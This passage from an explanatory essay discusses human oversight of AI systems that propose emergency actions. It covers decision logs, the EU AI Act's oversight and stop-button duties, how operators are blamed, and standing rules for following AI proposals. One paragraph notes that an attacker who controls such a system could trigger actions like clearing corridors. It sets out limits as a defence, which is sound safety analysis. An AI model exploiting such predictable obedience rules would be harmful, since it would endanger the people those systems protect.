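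Air traffic systems already record controllers' actions and conversations. Lim's disaster system attaches the time, the model version and the data sources to each recommendation. For emergency proposals, a useful record would also include the standing rule, the result of the check, the decision and the fallback. Companies should keep these records even when nothing goes wrong, much as airlines ask pilots to report every resolution advisory and compare the response with flight data. A complete log, including proposals that operators refused without harm, could begin to show how often unfamiliar instructions are sound, which fatality reports cannot show.

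### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed the duties for critical infrastructure and other listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems built into machinery and other products that already have their own safety laws have until August 2, 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

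The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the oversight duty. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation;
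- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The law requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, with some exceptions, so a company that wants two people to approve a blackout has to make that rule itself.

Article 14 covers overreliance but not underreliance, so an employer could satisfy it and still have operators who refuse every strange proposal. A rule to follow certain proposals at once is probably compatible with the article, as long as operators keep a real power to refuse. The requirement of a safe state also needs some thought, because in the battery room the usual way of shutting everything down would have sealed in the gas.

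The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Employers must stop using a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and must report serious incidents immediately. But the law does not require the simulator sessions described above. The amendment also weakened a separate duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI. Employers now only have to support the development of that knowledge.

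*Article 14* makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of overreliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this focus on awareness neglects design and context as causes. This criticism is important for emergencies because an operator may know that people trust machines too much and still have no time to check the proposed action.

Some emergency advisers may be exempt from these duties. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it directly protects against physical harm and its user is an officially designated critical entity, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The European Commission gives fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres as an example, so the battery-room system might well qualify. Systems that only inform staff or improve efficiency don't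 qualify. Older systems are also exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

### Blame

Operators may be punished for following a machine's wrong recommendation or for ignoring a correct one. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can shift responsibility for failures from designers to individual overseers, who become scapegoats. Lim reports that city staff asked who would be responsible for a wrong recommendation, and that detailed logs increased their trust. But logs can also be used as evidence to punish an operator.

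Judging operators by results would discourage good decisions. Suppose the battery-room detector is out of order and the staff correctly follow the proposal in all 20 alarms. In about ten of them, following it will turn out to be wrong, and the fans will visibly spread a fire. If managers punish those ten decisions, staff will learn to refuse such proposals, and the expected harm will rise from 20 units to 100.

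A company can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand that an inquiry will ask whether the operator applied the standing rule to what was known at the time. The managers who approved the rule would answer for the rule itself. The agreement should also protect an operator who breaks the rule for a specific reason it did not cover, such as seeing a person in the battery room. Otherwise staff have a reason to follow the card even when they can see it is wrong. The agreement binds only the company, not a court, and neither article of the AI Act described above protects an individual operator from discipline.

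### Objections to standing rules

Standing rules could teach people to stop thinking. Three Mile Island is good evidence of this risk, because the operators there trusted a well-learned rule too far. But they were not responding to an unfamiliar proposal, so having no standing rule for such proposals would not have made them think harder. Later nuclear procedures address the risk better by requiring several readings to agree. A standing rule for an AI system's proposals should likewise require each proposal to pass a check that it could fail.

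Attackers can also learn the rules. If a company always clears a corridor on the AI system's instruction, anyone who controls the system can clear the corridor whenever they like. The company should therefore reserve immediate obedience for actions that do little harm when unnecessary, such as clearing one corridor but not every hospital ward in a city at once, and should limit how often the system can trigger them.

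Operators can also apply the classes to an action that nobody foresaw, because the classes depend on what the action does rather than on what caused the emergency. No list of known emergencies would have included Dodge's fire, but the questions about his action are easy to answer. Getting into the ashes was impossible to undo once the main fire arrived, could kill the men if Dodge was wrong, and allowed no check in time. Even with those answers, the action does not fit comfortably in the table. For dangerous actions with such short windows, a company has to rehearse the likely ones or accept that the operator will have to compare two bad options.

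Operators may also misjudge what an action does, as they did at Three Mile Island. Before relying on the classes, a company could ask ten operators to independently sort 50 actions from past emergencies. If they classed an action differently, the company would need to rewrite the rules or give that action a rule of its own.
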